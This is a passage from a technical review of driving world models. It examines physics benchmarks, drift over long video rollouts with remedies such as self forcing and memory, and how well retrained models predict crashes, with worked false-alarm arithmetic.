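The planners in these tests, UniAD and VAD, are networks trained to imitate recorded human driving. Such policies can fail in closed loop even when no world model generates the images. NVIDIA's imitation policies, for instance, left the drivable area of a simulated highway after about a kilometre despite good open-loop results.

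Liang and colleagues don't report how the planners perform on the same routes with real or reconstructed images, which they would need to measure the planners' share of the failure. If the planners also covered only 15% of the distance with those images, most of the failure would come from the planners themselves.

Two results do suggest that the world models contribute to the low route completion. Under the same test procedure, route completion was roughly twice as high with the best video model as with the worst. Liang and colleagues also ran UniAD on real and generated clips of the same scenes, and its planned paths for the next second differed by more than half a metre on average, so faults in the generated images changed the planner's decisions. Kong and colleagues may be right to conclude that the generated worlds lack the causal and physical consistency that sustained driving requires,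 but a route completion of 13.5% can't establish this, because a weak planner could score about the same in a faithful simulator.

### General video models against driving models

In *DrivingGen*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models: seven general video generators, two models for robotics and five driving world models. They collected 400 starting frames from around the world, including many in snow, fog and darkness, and each model generated 100 front-camera frames from each starting frame. Half of the starting frames also came with a path for the ego vehicle to follow. The table gives results for six of the models on that half. Lower is better for FVD and path error.

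| Model | Type | FVD | Clips in which no road user vanishes abnormally | Path error (ADE) | Overall rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | general, commercial | 320.5 | 97.1% | 29.97 | 1 |
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | general, open | 194.4 | 90.3% | 27.39 | 2 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 14 billion | robotics | 260.5 | 89.9% | 22.38 | 4 |
| Vista, 2.5 billion | driving | 392.8 | 86.8% | 19.70 | 5 |
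| UniFuture, 3 billion | driving | 654.6 | 87.6% | 20.21 | 8 |
| VaViM, 1.2 billion | driving | 1,222 | 97.3% | 41.92 | 9 |

The general models mostly produced better-looking video and lost fewer road users, while Vista and UniFuture stayed closest to the path. No model did both well. A single measure can mislead, since VaViM lost the fewest road users of the 14 models but had the worst FVD and path error.

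Vista's lead on path error needs careful interpretation. The path was an optional input, and a general generator given only an image and a text description can't follow it as closely as a model that receives its coordinates. Zhou and colleagues also had to recover each path from the generated video, and they note that blur and unstable geometry interfere with this, so some of the error comes from the measurement.

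The comparison can't show why the general models kept road users in view more reliably. They were trained on far more varied video, and the open ones were also two to ten times larger than the driving models.

### Remembered cases or learned laws

Researchers disagree about whether more video will ever make these models physically reliable, and Motamed and colleagues describe both positions. Some argue that predicting the next frame well requires some grasp of how objects move and fall, so training on prediction should eventually lead a model to learn physics. Others argue that a model has trouble telling causes from coincidences if it only watches and never intervenes, and that it can produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns.

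The best-known evidence for the sceptical side is *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024) by Kang, Yue and colleagues. They trained video models on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which simple shapes moved and collided according to classical mechanics, so they knew the correct continuation of every clip. Within the range of the training data, the models predicted motion almost perfectly. Scaling helped when a test clip combined familiar elements in a new way, but larger models and more data did not make the predictions reliable outside the training range. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) summarises the result by saying that the models imitated the nearest training example. For instance, a model given a ball moving faster than any in its training data would tend to slow it to a familiar speed.

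If driving world models work this way, they will be least reliable in the situations that developers most want to simulate. For example, high-speed skids are rare in any driving log, and the most similar training example is probably a car that doesn't skid.

In January 2025, Motamed and colleagues found a similar weakness using real footage. They filmed 66 short experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and had eight models continue the videos. On a scale where two recordings of the same experiment score 100%, the best model scored 29.5%. Video models have improved a great deal since then.

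### Physics tests from 2026

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested whether the nearest-case account explains how generators fail. They asked three open models for videos with a particular value of a physical quantity, such as gravity, and worked out the value in each video from the motion. If a model imitates the nearest case, the value in the video should follow the request up to the edge of the familiar range and then stay there. The value should instead shift towards a single default, such as Earth's gravity, for every request if the model falls back on that default.

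Neither happened in the two models that gave usable results. The gravity in their videos depended mainly on the random seed, which sets the noise that generation starts from. With one seed, CogVideoX produced roughly the same gravity whether the request was for 5 or 15 metres per second squared. With another seed, it produced a different value that was just as unaffected by the request. This failure is more basic than the one Kang and colleagues found, because it occurs well inside the familiar range. But the test scenes were simple drawings, unlike most training footage, and many clips contained no motion that Khanbayov and Kurban could measure.

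*PhysResponse* extends this kind of test to newer models and more realistic scenes. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated gravity, friction and speed by rerunning the simulator with different values until its motion matched the generated video. On correct videos, the method was off by 3.6% for gravity and 1.4% for friction. The best of the ten models, MiniMax-H3, was off by 73.5% and 68.7%. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, the motion it generated matched a gravity of 11.8 metres per second squared, which is stronger than Earth's.

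For driving, friction matters more than gravity. A car that brakes from speed v needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is gravity. At 50 km/h, a car stops in about 12 m on a road with a μ of 0.8, but needs about 33 m if μ is 0.3, a plausible value for snow. A world model that adds snow to a scene but lets other cars brake as if the road were dry would make the scene look more dangerous than it is to drive in. Simulators like OmniDreams avoid part of this problem because separate software moves the vehicles.

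These tests do have a weakness as evidence about physical knowledge. A model may fail to connect the number in a prompt with the motion in a video, even if it can continue ordinary motion correctly. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid the problem by comparing two objects in the same scene. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, for example, whatever the scale of the picture or the frame rate. Each test computes a quantity F for both objects that should be equal, and for most of the tests the score is

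S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

so a perfect match scores 1. The six generators averaged between 0.15 and 0.42, although all of them scored around 0.8 on a standard benchmark of visual quality. All six did worst or nearly worst on momentum, where a ball rolls down a ramp and pushes a block. That test involves contact, as a road collision does.

*Apple-π* (2026) reports similar results, with a best score of 0.473 among video models. This score is harder to interpret because it also covers tasks such as reproducing printed numbers. Wan2.2 scored 0.645 on reading the numbers and 0.149 on generating the motion.

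### A law that models learned without a physics loss

A model may have learned some physics even if its output is physically wrong. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that researchers could tell from a video model's internal activity whether a scene was physically plausible, even though the same model generated videos that broke the relevant physical laws. This is weaker evidence of learned physics than it may seem, because the model may not use that information when it generates video.

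More direct evidence came in November 2026, when Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six pretrained video models to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They used 5,206 simulated videos and ordinary flow matching, with no physical law in the loss. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests.

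The researchers then checked for an effect that is easy to miss. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

T ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ² / 16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. A swing of 60° takes about 7% longer than one of 10°. The training videos contained little trace of this, because only 1% of the two-second segments swung beyond 45°. Yet after seeing two seconds of motion, five of the six models reproduced the effect.

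When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the two seconds of history with a false swing whose period didn't depend on the angle, the models still gave wide swings longer periods, so they weren't simply copying the rhythm they had been shown. They also didn't fall back on the nearest training example. The training lamps had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 m, and the tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m. The best model, Wan, gave these test lamps periods that implied lengths within about 6% of the true ones, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away.

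Wan was the only model to reproduce the effect from a single frame, and it did so with only three of four random seeds. HunyuanVideo left the lamp motionless at 60°, as if there were no gravity, but swung it correctly when given two seconds of preceding video. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the law but could not infer the state to which it applies. A pendulum's motion depends on its position and velocity, and a single frame shows only its position.

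In road scenes too, a car waiting at a junction and a car entering it at speed can look identical in one sharp frame. Valeo's models start from a single frame, which doesn't show speed, whereas X-World can infer speed from the short history it receives. If an error comes from missing information such as speed, supplying more history may fix it without any increase in scale.

The lamp study weakens the claim that video models can only match remembered cases, but it doesn't show that a driving model has learned the physics of traffic. The models were trained on one kind of object, seen from the side against a black background, and the new lengths were only slightly outside the training range. The loss also gave the lamp 70% of the weight, far more than its share of the pixels, whereas an ordinary driving loss gives no extra weight to a distant pedestrian.

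The method also failed to reproduce impacts accurately. When Li, Wang and colleagues added a rocking block that strikes the floor, the generated block lost only about 31% of the rotational speed it should have lost at each impact. They suggest that the pendulum effect shapes every swing, while an impact is over almost at once and leaves little for the model to learn from. Collisions between cars are just as brief, so they may be hard to learn for the same reason.

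### The case for scale

One argument for scale is that web video shows how many kinds of objects look and move, while driving logs contain plenty of cars and lane markings but few falling ladders or loose animals. A model trained first on web video should therefore need less driving footage to handle an unusual scene. Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general world model, which is consistent with this argument.

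The lamp study supports it most clearly, because it included two models without general video pretraining. On tests that resembled the training videos, these two models were about twice as accurate as Wan. But when the scene contained three objects, both merged them into one object in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the objects separate. Kang and colleagues' models were also trained only on simulated scenes, which may explain why they relied so heavily on memorized cases.

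Larger models also seem to do better, although *Principia* concludes that size does not help. Thozhiyoor and colleagues base that conclusion on uneven results, but their average scores rise with size in both families they tested at two sizes. Wan's score rose from 0.205 with 5 billion parameters to 0.419 with 14 billion, and it improved on seven of eight phenomena. Cosmos's score rose from 0.148 with 2 billion to 0.199 with 14 billion, and it improved on five phenomena and got worse on three. Both families got worse on momentum, and two sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law. The larger models obeyed more of the tested relations, but this does not show that further scaling would fix contact between objects.

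### The case for structure

Supporters of added structure argue that a model should represent geometry explicitly, since images alone leave it ambiguous. In a simple camera, a point that lies X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a horizontal distance of

x = F·X / Z

from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels. With an F of 1,000, a post 2 m to the side and 20 m ahead appears 100 pixels from the centre. So does a post 4 m to the side and 40 m ahead. After the car drives 5 m, the near post should be at 133 pixels and the far one at 114. A model that gets the depth wrong can produce a perfect first frame and then move the post to the wrong place.

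DiST-4D is trained with depth supervision, which teaches it to output a distance as well as a colour for each part of the image. Liang and colleagues credit this design for much of its success in WorldLens. They tested geometry by rebuilding each generated video as a three-dimensional scene and viewing it from new positions, including one a metre to the side. MagicDrive's scenes were full of floating debris, while DiST-4D's were clean.

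In WorldLens, Kong and colleagues write that depth supervision and related design choices cut both photometric and geometric error by about 55%. Their table supports that figure only for photometric error, which compares the colours of the rebuilt scene with those of the original video and was 0.140 for MagicDrive and 0.066 for DiST-4D. Geometric error, which compares depth with that of the real scene, was only about 30% lower for DiST-4D, at 0.080 against 0.115. OpenDWM matched DiST-4D's photometric error, and DriveDreamer-2 had a lower geometric error, at 0.073. DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2 also both started from real frames, which could explain part of their advantage. Depth supervision therefore looks promising, but these results don't isolate its effect.

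Better geometry also doesn't guarantee better physics. A model can keep a car the right size as it approaches and still get its braking wrong. *PhysResponse* includes VideoGPA, a smaller Wan model further trained for three-dimensional consistency. Compared with the original model, its gravity error fell from 94.9% to 86.5% and its friction error from 130.3% to 101.1%, but its speed error rose from 85.8% to 91.1%.

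Training on different data helped more. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the same Wan model on simulated videos with varied gravity, friction and speed, and added an input that represents the requested numbers directly. On types of interaction absent from this training, the gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and the speed error from 93% to between 13% and 16%. Real driving logs rarely contain such controlled variation, because nobody can repeat the same traffic scene with only the friction changed. More accurate motion did not always produce the correct event when a small change in conditions should decide, for instance, whether one object hits another. These changes made both versions more likely to get both outcomes right with shorter prompts, but made one of them less likely to do so with prompts that also described the starting layout.

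A more thorough option, one of the hybrids that Zidan and colleagues suggest, is to have a physics simulator compute where everything goes and use the video model only for appearance. They observe that video models capture regularities that usually agree with physics but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. A simulator enforces the laws its programmers put in, but someone has to specify every object and its properties. OmniDreams already had trouble with objects that its layout drawing left out.

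Supporters of scale could reply that a large enough model would learn depth from ordinary video. Training the same driving model at several sizes, with and without depth supervision, would test this. If the gap in geometric error between the two versions shrank as the models grew, scale would be replacing depth supervision. None of these studies includes that experiment.

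## Staying consistent over long simulations

A simulated drive across a town lasts several minutes, far longer than the clips in most tests of realism. In that time, a scene that starts out convincing can deteriorate until it is useless for testing driving.

### How small errors build up

Drift begins when a model trained to continue real footage has to continue its own output:

1. The model receives a second or so of real video and generates the first chunk, which contains a small error, such as a slightly smeared edge on a van.
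2. That chunk becomes part of the input for the next one. The model never trained on vans with smeared edges, so its next prediction is a little worse and the smear spreads.
3. After enough chunks, the input looks unlike anything in the training footage, and the van may merge with the wall behind it.

Researchers call this mismatch between real inputs in training and generated inputs in use exposure bias.

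Some of the drift follows a pattern. *HorizonDrive* (2026), a paper on a driving world model from Wuhan University, Horizon Robotics and other institutions, found that errors were similar across scenes early in a rollout and became more specific to each scene later. *LongForcing* (2026), from Alibaba's mapping division and Tsinghua University, covers general video and interactive worlds, not driving. In 20 of its rollouts, the compressed video shifted in a consistent direction over time. A model can learn to correct recurring errors like these, so most remedies change the training.

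### What ten minutes demands

Suppose a model generates half-second chunks, and each chunk has a 0.1% chance of a breakdown that ruins the rest of the rollout. Ten minutes takes 1,200 chunks, so the share of rollouts that survive is

0.999^1200 ≈ 0.30

For 99% of ten-minute rollouts to survive, the chance of a breakdown per chunk must fall by a factor of roughly 120, to about 0.0008%. A 20-second test would rarely reveal the problem, because at the original rate 96% of rollouts would get through its 40 chunks. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of ten-minute rollouts survive, a developer would need about 300 of them with no breakdowns, or 50 hours of simulated driving.

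The example leaves out two things. Drift can make breakdowns more likely as a rollout goes on, so extrapolating from a short test may give too favourable an answer. On the other hand, some rollouts recover. The *LongForcing* team describes both effects with a formula that, in simplified notation, is

b′ = (1 − b)·a + b·(1 − r)

where b is the share of rollouts in a degraded state, b′ is the share one step later, a is the chance that a good rollout degrades, and r is the chance that a degraded one recovers. With an r of zero, this is the survival example. If a is 0.1% and r is 10%, the degraded share levels off at a/(a + r), or about 1%, instead of reaching 70% after ten minutes. Even a brief fault can spoil a test, though. If a phantom car appears for half a second and the policy brakes for it, the picture may recover, but the policy has already braked.

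### Drift and forgetting

A model can also produce sharp, plausible video for ten minutes and still change a building while it is out of view. This failure, called forgetting, has a different cause from drift. *HorizonDrive* generates each chunk from the latest 11 frames, which cover about a second. If a bus hides a parked car for two seconds, those frames no longer show the car. If a layout drawing still has a box in the right place, the model will draw a car there, but it may be a different one.

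*ZYT-World* (2026), a driving simulator from the ZYT AI team, has the same difficulty when it runs without its added memory. Once a place has left the model's limited history, the model redraws it based on what streets generally look like. A larger model might draw a better street, but however much footage it was trained on, it could not reproduce the car that was parked there unless that information was in its input or stored separately.

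The two problems can occur independently. *X-World 1.6* (2026), XPeng's paper on the successor to X-World, reports that the new model supports rollouts of more than 30 seconds but may still fail to restore what was visible before a long occlusion.

### Training on the model's own rollouts

The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to train the model on the kind of input it will get in use. Xun Huang and colleagues introduced a widely used version, self forcing, in 2025. It trains a fast model, the student, with the help of a slower one, the teacher:

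1. The student generates several chunks in a row, each one from its own earlier output.
2. The program adds noise to the result, and two other networks estimate what the clean video was. The teacher, trained on real footage, estimates something close to realistic video. The other network, continually retrained on the student's output, estimates something close to what the student usually produces.
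3. The program adjusts the student so that its output moves towards the teacher's estimate and away from the other network's.
4. The steps repeat with new rollouts.

The student's video doesn't have to match a recording frame by frame. That matters because a rollout can depart from the recording and still be realistic.

The weakness is that the teacher can evaluate only short clips, often about five seconds long. If it compares every part of a clip with every other part, doubling the clip's length roughly quadruples the computation needed for those comparisons. The teacher therefore never evaluates faults that appear only after a minute.

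### HorizonDrive

The *HorizonDrive* team's answer is to let the teacher generate long videos chunk by chunk too. An ordinary teacher would drift, so the team first trains it to recover:

1. The model rolls out from real footage, and the program stores the flawed video.
2. The program cuts the flawed video at some point and gives the model the frames before the cut.
3. The model has to generate the real frames that came after that point in the recording.

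Training begins with cuts late in the rollout, where the damage is severe, and moves towards earlier ones. The recovered model then serves as the teacher. It generates 40 frames at a time, while the student generates 10 and trains on rollouts of 20 chunks. Neither needs more memory as the video gets longer.

For comparison, the team retrained three existing methods on the same 1.3-billion-parameter base model, with the same driving data and controls. The results below are for nuScenes clips of about 20 seconds, and lower is better in every column. Heading error is the average error in the camera's direction. Path mismatch measures how much the shape of the car's path differs from the real one.

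| Method | FID | FVD | Heading error | Path mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 41.53 | 161.00 | 3.47° | 6.22 |
| Self-Forcing++ | 28.84 | 147.57 | 3.78° | 3.61 |
| LongLive | 29.05 | 161.41 | 3.28° | 3.65 |
| *HorizonDrive* | 13.82 | 92.99 | 2.60° | 3.27 |

*HorizonDrive* also plots FID over 19 successive chunks, or about 19 seconds. FID stayed level for its own model and rose steadily for Self-Forcing++. The *HorizonDrive* model's FID was 12.54 when it generated a single chunk and 13.82 when it generated twenty, so image quality fell only slightly over the longer rollout.

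A level curve over 19 seconds is progress, but it is weak evidence of stability over ten minutes. With the 0.1% chance of breakdown in the earlier example, about 6 of the 150 test clips would break down within 19 seconds, and a score computed over all the clips could easily fail to reveal them.

Tuning may also explain part of the gap between the methods. During training, *HorizonDrive* uses guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the controls, and reduces it on a schedule. With guidance at full range throughout, its FVD was 184, worse than all three competitors. The competitors kept their original settings, and some might have improved with similar tuning.

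The team's tests of its own variants are better evidence for recovery training because they hold guidance fixed. FVD was 142 without recovery training, 129 when only the student started from the recovered model, 108 when only the teacher did, and 93 when both did. The teacher's quality evidently matters most. However, recovery training also added 10,000 training steps on nuScenes, and these tests include no variant given as many extra steps of ordinary training.

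### LongForcing and the length of supervision

*LongForcing* instead trains a teacher that can judge 321 frames at once, about 20 seconds. It argues that a model's video can look right in every short stretch and still be wrong overall. Suppose half of all cars in the training videos are red and half are blue. One model keeps each car's colour, and another switches it after every frame. A teacher that judges single frames can't distinguish the two models, because both produce the same mixture of red and blue. Detecting the switch requires at least two frames, and detecting slower changes requires longer stretches.

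The team also proves a limit on how much worse than its teacher a student can be within the length it trains on:

P(student fails) ≤ P(teacher fails) + √(D/2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the student's whole rollouts differs from the teacher's. The bound guarantees that the student fails at most one percentage point more often than the teacher only if D is at most 0.0002. The bound does not protect against drift in the teacher itself or faults that begin after the supervised length.

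In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, longer supervision roughly halved the drift score after 59 seconds, from 67.46 with 81 frames to 31.91 with 321. In a separate test of interactive worlds, the strict measure of how accurately the model followed user commands rose from 42.9% to 85.2%. Some drift remained, and longer supervision didn't always help. The overall score for 30-second videos fell from 81.87 with 81 frames to 78.02 with 161. Each length had its own teacher, so a poor teacher at 161 frames could explain the drop.

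This approach takes a lot of computation for driving tests. At 16 frames a second, ten minutes is about 30 times as long as 321 frames, so comparing every part with every other would take about 900 times as much computation. *HorizonDrive* avoids that increase, but only works as long as its teacher stays stable.

### Tracing a fault back to an earlier chunk

Another limitation of standard self forcing is that, to save memory, the program treats earlier chunks as fixed when it corrects a later one. If a faint glare looks harmless in one chunk but grows into a white patch three chunks later, the program corrects the patch but never adjusts how the model produced the glare.

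XPeng's Connected Self Forcing restores the link between a later error and the earlier chunks that caused it. After a rollout, it replays selected calculations and traces the error back through the stored history to those chunks. The team then extends the training to longer rollouts and a longer teacher window.

The measured gains in *X-World 1.6* are small. One test uses a similarity score to track how quickly an object's appearance changes. Each time the gap between two frames doubled, similarity fell by 0.0257 in the original X-World, 0.0241 in the new version with plain self forcing, and 0.0228 with Connected Self Forcing and longer training. The new version also had twice as much training data and other changes, so about half of the improvement appeared before the new training methods were added.

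Connected Self Forcing also reduced the geometric disagreement between cameras, from 0.181 m to 0.169 m. But plain self forcing with longer training did just as well, at 0.168 m. For each of 30 scenes, human annotators compared a video from the new version of X-World with one from the old version. They rated the new version better in 17 scenes, the old version better in 11, and the two equal in 2.

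### Memory and recorded places

Better training on rollouts can't restore a building that is no longer in the model's input. *X-World 1.6* can instead take the static surroundings from a recording:

1. Software reconstructs the recorded street in three dimensions and removes moving objects.
2. As the simulated car moves, the software renders the reconstruction from each new position.
3. The video model receives this rendering along with the car's movement and the traffic layout, and generates the camera images.

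The reconstruction doesn't change during the simulation, so the reference for a building is as good after ten minutes as after ten seconds. To teach the model to use such references, XPeng built about a million examples, each pairing a real video that the model had to generate with a rendering that followed a different path.

The reconstruction protects only what someone recorded. The model generates everything else from general knowledge and can fail to reproduce it later. For example, a delivery van that it generated on a side street isn't in the reconstruction. XPeng's team shows images with and without the reference, but its consistency comparisons don't isolate how much the reference contributes.

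*ZYT-World* stores earlier views instead of a three-dimensional scene. At each step, it searches for stored views from within 20 m of the car's current position and 45° of its heading. It picks three of these, at least 1.5 m apart, and adds the one closest in time. Training this memory requires two drives through the same place, which fleet recordings rarely contain. The team therefore reconstructed recorded scenes and rendered a second path through each, producing nearly a million pairs.

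The version with memory scored somewhat better on ordinary test clips, with a perceptual error (a measure of visible difference from the real video) of 0.216, against 0.241 without memory. The two versions were trained separately, so memory may not be the only cause of the difference. The memory is meant to help with return visits, but the team tested those only through selected examples, in which signs and parked vehicles kept their appearance better with memory.

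A less demanding form of anchoring keeps the opening frames in the model's input permanently. Developers disagree about its value. *X-World 1.6* and *ZYT-World* use it, but *HorizonDrive* argues that it transfers poorly to driving because the car moves fast and the scene changes quickly. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 400 m in 30 seconds. By then the opening frames no longer show any of the buildings around it, though they can still help keep colours and brightness stable.

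Developers can also avoid long rollouts. To reproduce a known event, XPeng's team starts the simulation from real footage recorded shortly before it. This limits drift, but a short simulation can't reveal problems that develop over a long drive, such as a policy that gradually strays off course.

### How much came from scale

On one scene, the 9-billion-parameter model of Besnier and colleagues stayed coherent for five seconds, about twice as long as the next largest model. This is the clearest driving example of a gain from scale. *HorizonDrive* kept its image quality for about 20 seconds with only 1.3 billion parameters. The comparison favors *HorizonDrive*, because it receives a map and the positions of other road users for every chunk, whereas the models of Besnier and colleagues started from a single frame. Still, its result shows that large gains are possible without a larger model.

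The best evidence that scale reduces rollout error comes from robots. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters at Meta to predict how a scene changes as a robot acts. The models predict compressed features instead of images. The error followed

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ·ln C) + E

where C is training compute, E is the floor, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The γ term lets the rate of improvement change as compute grows. On real robots, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking something up. Smaller ones often opened it by accident.

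Half of the training loss in that study came from the models' own rollouts, so the training already addressed exposure bias. Scale helped under those conditions, but the result doesn't show that scale could replace such training.

*Nano World Models* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models also generated better robot video, with FID falling from 55 at 40 million parameters to 36 at about 460 million. But those clips contained only three generated frames. Longer rollouts of a video game were tested at only one model size, and errors accumulated over their 46 generated frames. Using more computation per frame reduced the error throughout. This suggests that anything that makes each frame more accurate, including scale, should slow drift.

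Scaling may not slow drift enough. If the chance of a breakdown fell in proportion to the removable part of Valeo's loss, reducing that chance 120-fold would take about 30 trillion times as much compute. Nobody has shown that the two are proportional, and breakdowns may become rare much faster than the loss falls. Still, the calculation gives developers a reason to look for a better method before relying on scale alone.

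*LongForcing*'s 5-billion-parameter model scored 76.8 for following commands over 60 seconds, while LingBot-World v2, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 36.1. The smaller model scored higher because it remained controllable far more often. The benchmark multiplies each score by the model's control rate, which was 88% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger. Without that multiplication, the scores are about 87 and 89. The comparison seems to favour method over size, but the two models also differed in training data.

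Scale and method are also harder to tell apart here than elsewhere. Extending supervision from 81 to 321 frames uses the same algorithm with longer videos and more compute, and *LongForcing* describes it as a form of scaling. Training several sizes of driving model, each with short and long rollouts, would separate the effects of model size and rollout length, but none of the driving studies here does this.

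### Why claims of minutes are hard to compare

A model with a fixed input window can keep generating video for as long as its computer runs, so a video's length alone is little evidence that the model stays consistent. Teams often take their measurements on shorter videos than the ones they display.

| System | Longest rollout with a score across many cases | Longest rollout shown as an example |
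|---|---|---|
| *ZYT-World* | 7.2 seconds | 30 seconds |
| *HorizonDrive* | about 20 seconds | about 1 minute |
| *LongForcing* (not driving) | 60 seconds | 24 hours |

*ZYT-World* credits both its own system and *HorizonDrive* with minute-scale rollouts in its comparison of driving models. As evidence for its own system, it presents two 30-second examples, and it leaves a larger study of stability to future work.

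The models also receive different amounts of information about the scene. In the nuScenes tests, *HorizonDrive* receives road layouts and boxes that match the recording and show where every marked vehicle should be. The tests therefore mainly measure whether it can keep drawing the scene well, not whether it could keep track of traffic without those boxes. The team also connected the model to a driving policy that chose its own path, but reports only examples from that test.

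### What a stable image score can miss

FID and FVD are computed over whole collections of images or videos, so they don't measure whether a particular car is still there. FID can stay the same even if every parked car turns into a different, equally realistic one.

*ZYT-World* shows that image scores can improve while scene content becomes less accurate. Its slow teacher model had an FID of 11.64, and a faster version that generates each step in two passes had a better FID of 9.97. The team also ran object-recognition software on the generated and real videos and measured how well the detected objects agreed. On this measure, the faster version scored 0.574, compared with 0.712 for the teacher.

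Path scores can also miss errors that matter for safety. The path mismatch score in the *HorizonDrive* comparison allows for differences in timing, so a car that follows the right path but brakes a second late could still score well.

A traditional simulator keeps a list of objects, so a tester can look up whether a parked car is still there. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 papers on world models and found that 40% made stability a main contribution. But only 6 of the 163 papers that built a system offered a way to look up the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. With the rest, a tester has to infer from the images whether an object is still there.

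A more informative test would define breakdowns in advance, such as a nearby vehicle vanishing or a traffic light changing without cause, and report the share of rollouts that have had none by the end of each minute. To test for forgetting, the tester could drive the simulated car round the block and check whether the same buildings and parked cars are still there.

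## Predicting collisions and the effects of a different action

A simulated scene can stay sharp and consistent for minutes and still show the wrong outcome. Collisions are the outcome that matters most for planning and safety testing, but ordinary driving logs contain almost none.

### A hundred real crashes

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, published by the Wisconsin researchers in November 2026, tests models on 100 dashcam recordings from MM-AU, a dataset of real accidents. In each recording, the car carrying the camera crashed. Predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one camera image and the path the car really took, but nothing about how other road users would move. It then generated 25 frames, and annotators who did not know which model had produced a video decided whether it showed a collision.

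When started half a second before impact, Vista generated the crash in 9% of scenes, GEM in 12%, and a model the researchers had retrained on accident footage in 86%. Vista and GEM did better when started closer to impact, but their recall (the share of real crashes that they generated) was low at every starting point. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since with 100 scenes the 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 16% for Vista and 78% to 91% for the retrained model. The difficulty of predicting far ahead can't explain it either, because a car at 50 km/h travels only 7 m in half a second.

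In both open models, the most common fault was that the simulated car left its given path, for instance by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the car never reached the other vehicle, because that vehicle kept pace with it or the whole scene froze. These two faults account for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded from view. One recording shows a van crossing in front of the car just before a side collision. In Vista's version the van vanished, and in GEM's the car stopped.

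Some models follow paths badly even when nothing dangerous is happening, so a car that leaves its path isn't necessarily a sign of survivorship bias. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on ordinary manoeuvres such as lane changes and stops. On one dataset, Vista's average path error was about eight times that of the paper's own model. Poor control may therefore explain some of Vista's missing crashes. Counting how often Vista leaves the path in calm scenes from the same dashcams would help to separate this cause from survivorship bias.

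### Retraining on accident footage

The Wisconsin researchers retrained Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model, with different data and a different loss. They call the result a neutral world model because it should not be biased toward either safe or dangerous endings.

The new training set combines 7,700 routine clips from nuScenes with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show a crash. The researchers repeated clips with turns so that straight driving would not dominate. Crashes then made up 41% of the training examples.

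The new loss gives more weight to the parts of the picture that contain road users. Leaving out a factor for the noise level, it is

L = Σ Wᵢ · (ẑᵢ − zᵢ)², with Wᵢ = 1 + Aᵢ

where zᵢ is one value in the compressed real video and ẑᵢ is the model's estimate of it. Aᵢ comes from the boxes around road users and is largest where those boxes affect the compressed video. The background keeps its ordinary weight of 1, so the model still has to get the road right.

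The study doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 86%. A model trained on accident footage with an ordinary loss might have predicted nearly as many crashes, or far fewer. The researchers tested the model without the extra weight only on a different task, in which boxes marked where other road users should go. The weighting helped there, especially with pedestrians.

The retrained model also had an advantage in the test because it had trained on thousands of other MM-AU clips, while the researchers used Vista and GEM as released. Fine-tuning Vista on only the routine MM-AU clips would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar footage.

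The path may also reveal that a crash occurs. The accident clips run at about six frames a second, and the retrained model receives the car's position at four moments, the earliest about 0.8 seconds after the prediction starts. When the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions come after the crash and may reflect a sudden halt. A model trained on thousands of crashes could learn to associate such a path with a collision. The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens this clue but may not remove it.

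### False alarms and the base rate

A model could reach 100% recall by generating a crash every time, so recall means little without the false alarm rate. On 50 routine clips from MM-AU, the retrained model generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 routine clips from nuScenes, no model exceeded 1%.

The difference between 8% and 86% on footage from the same dataset suggests that the retrained model responds to the situation and not just to the look of dashcam footage. But the 8% is only four of 50 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The routine clips also don't test the model on near misses, which look most like crashes, so a model that generated a collision in every near miss could still do well on them.

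Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high when crashes are rare. Suppose that 1 clip in 10,000 leads to a crash, and that a model has 86% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million clips:

- 100 lead to a crash, and the model predicts 86 of them.
- 999,900 end safely, and the model predicts a crash in about 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,085 predicted crashes, 86 are real (about 0.85%) and 9,999 are false alarms. If each clip covers four seconds, a car that checked one clip after another would get a false warning about every seven minutes.

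The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,600 for half of the warnings to be real. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 35,000 safe clips with no false alarms, but the study had 150 routine clips.

The same model is better suited to comparing paths the planner is already unsure about than to searching ordinary driving for danger. If a planner has two candidate paths and exactly one leads to a crash, the base rate of crashes is 50%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, nearly 99% of the predicted crashes would be real.

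### Choosing between two paths

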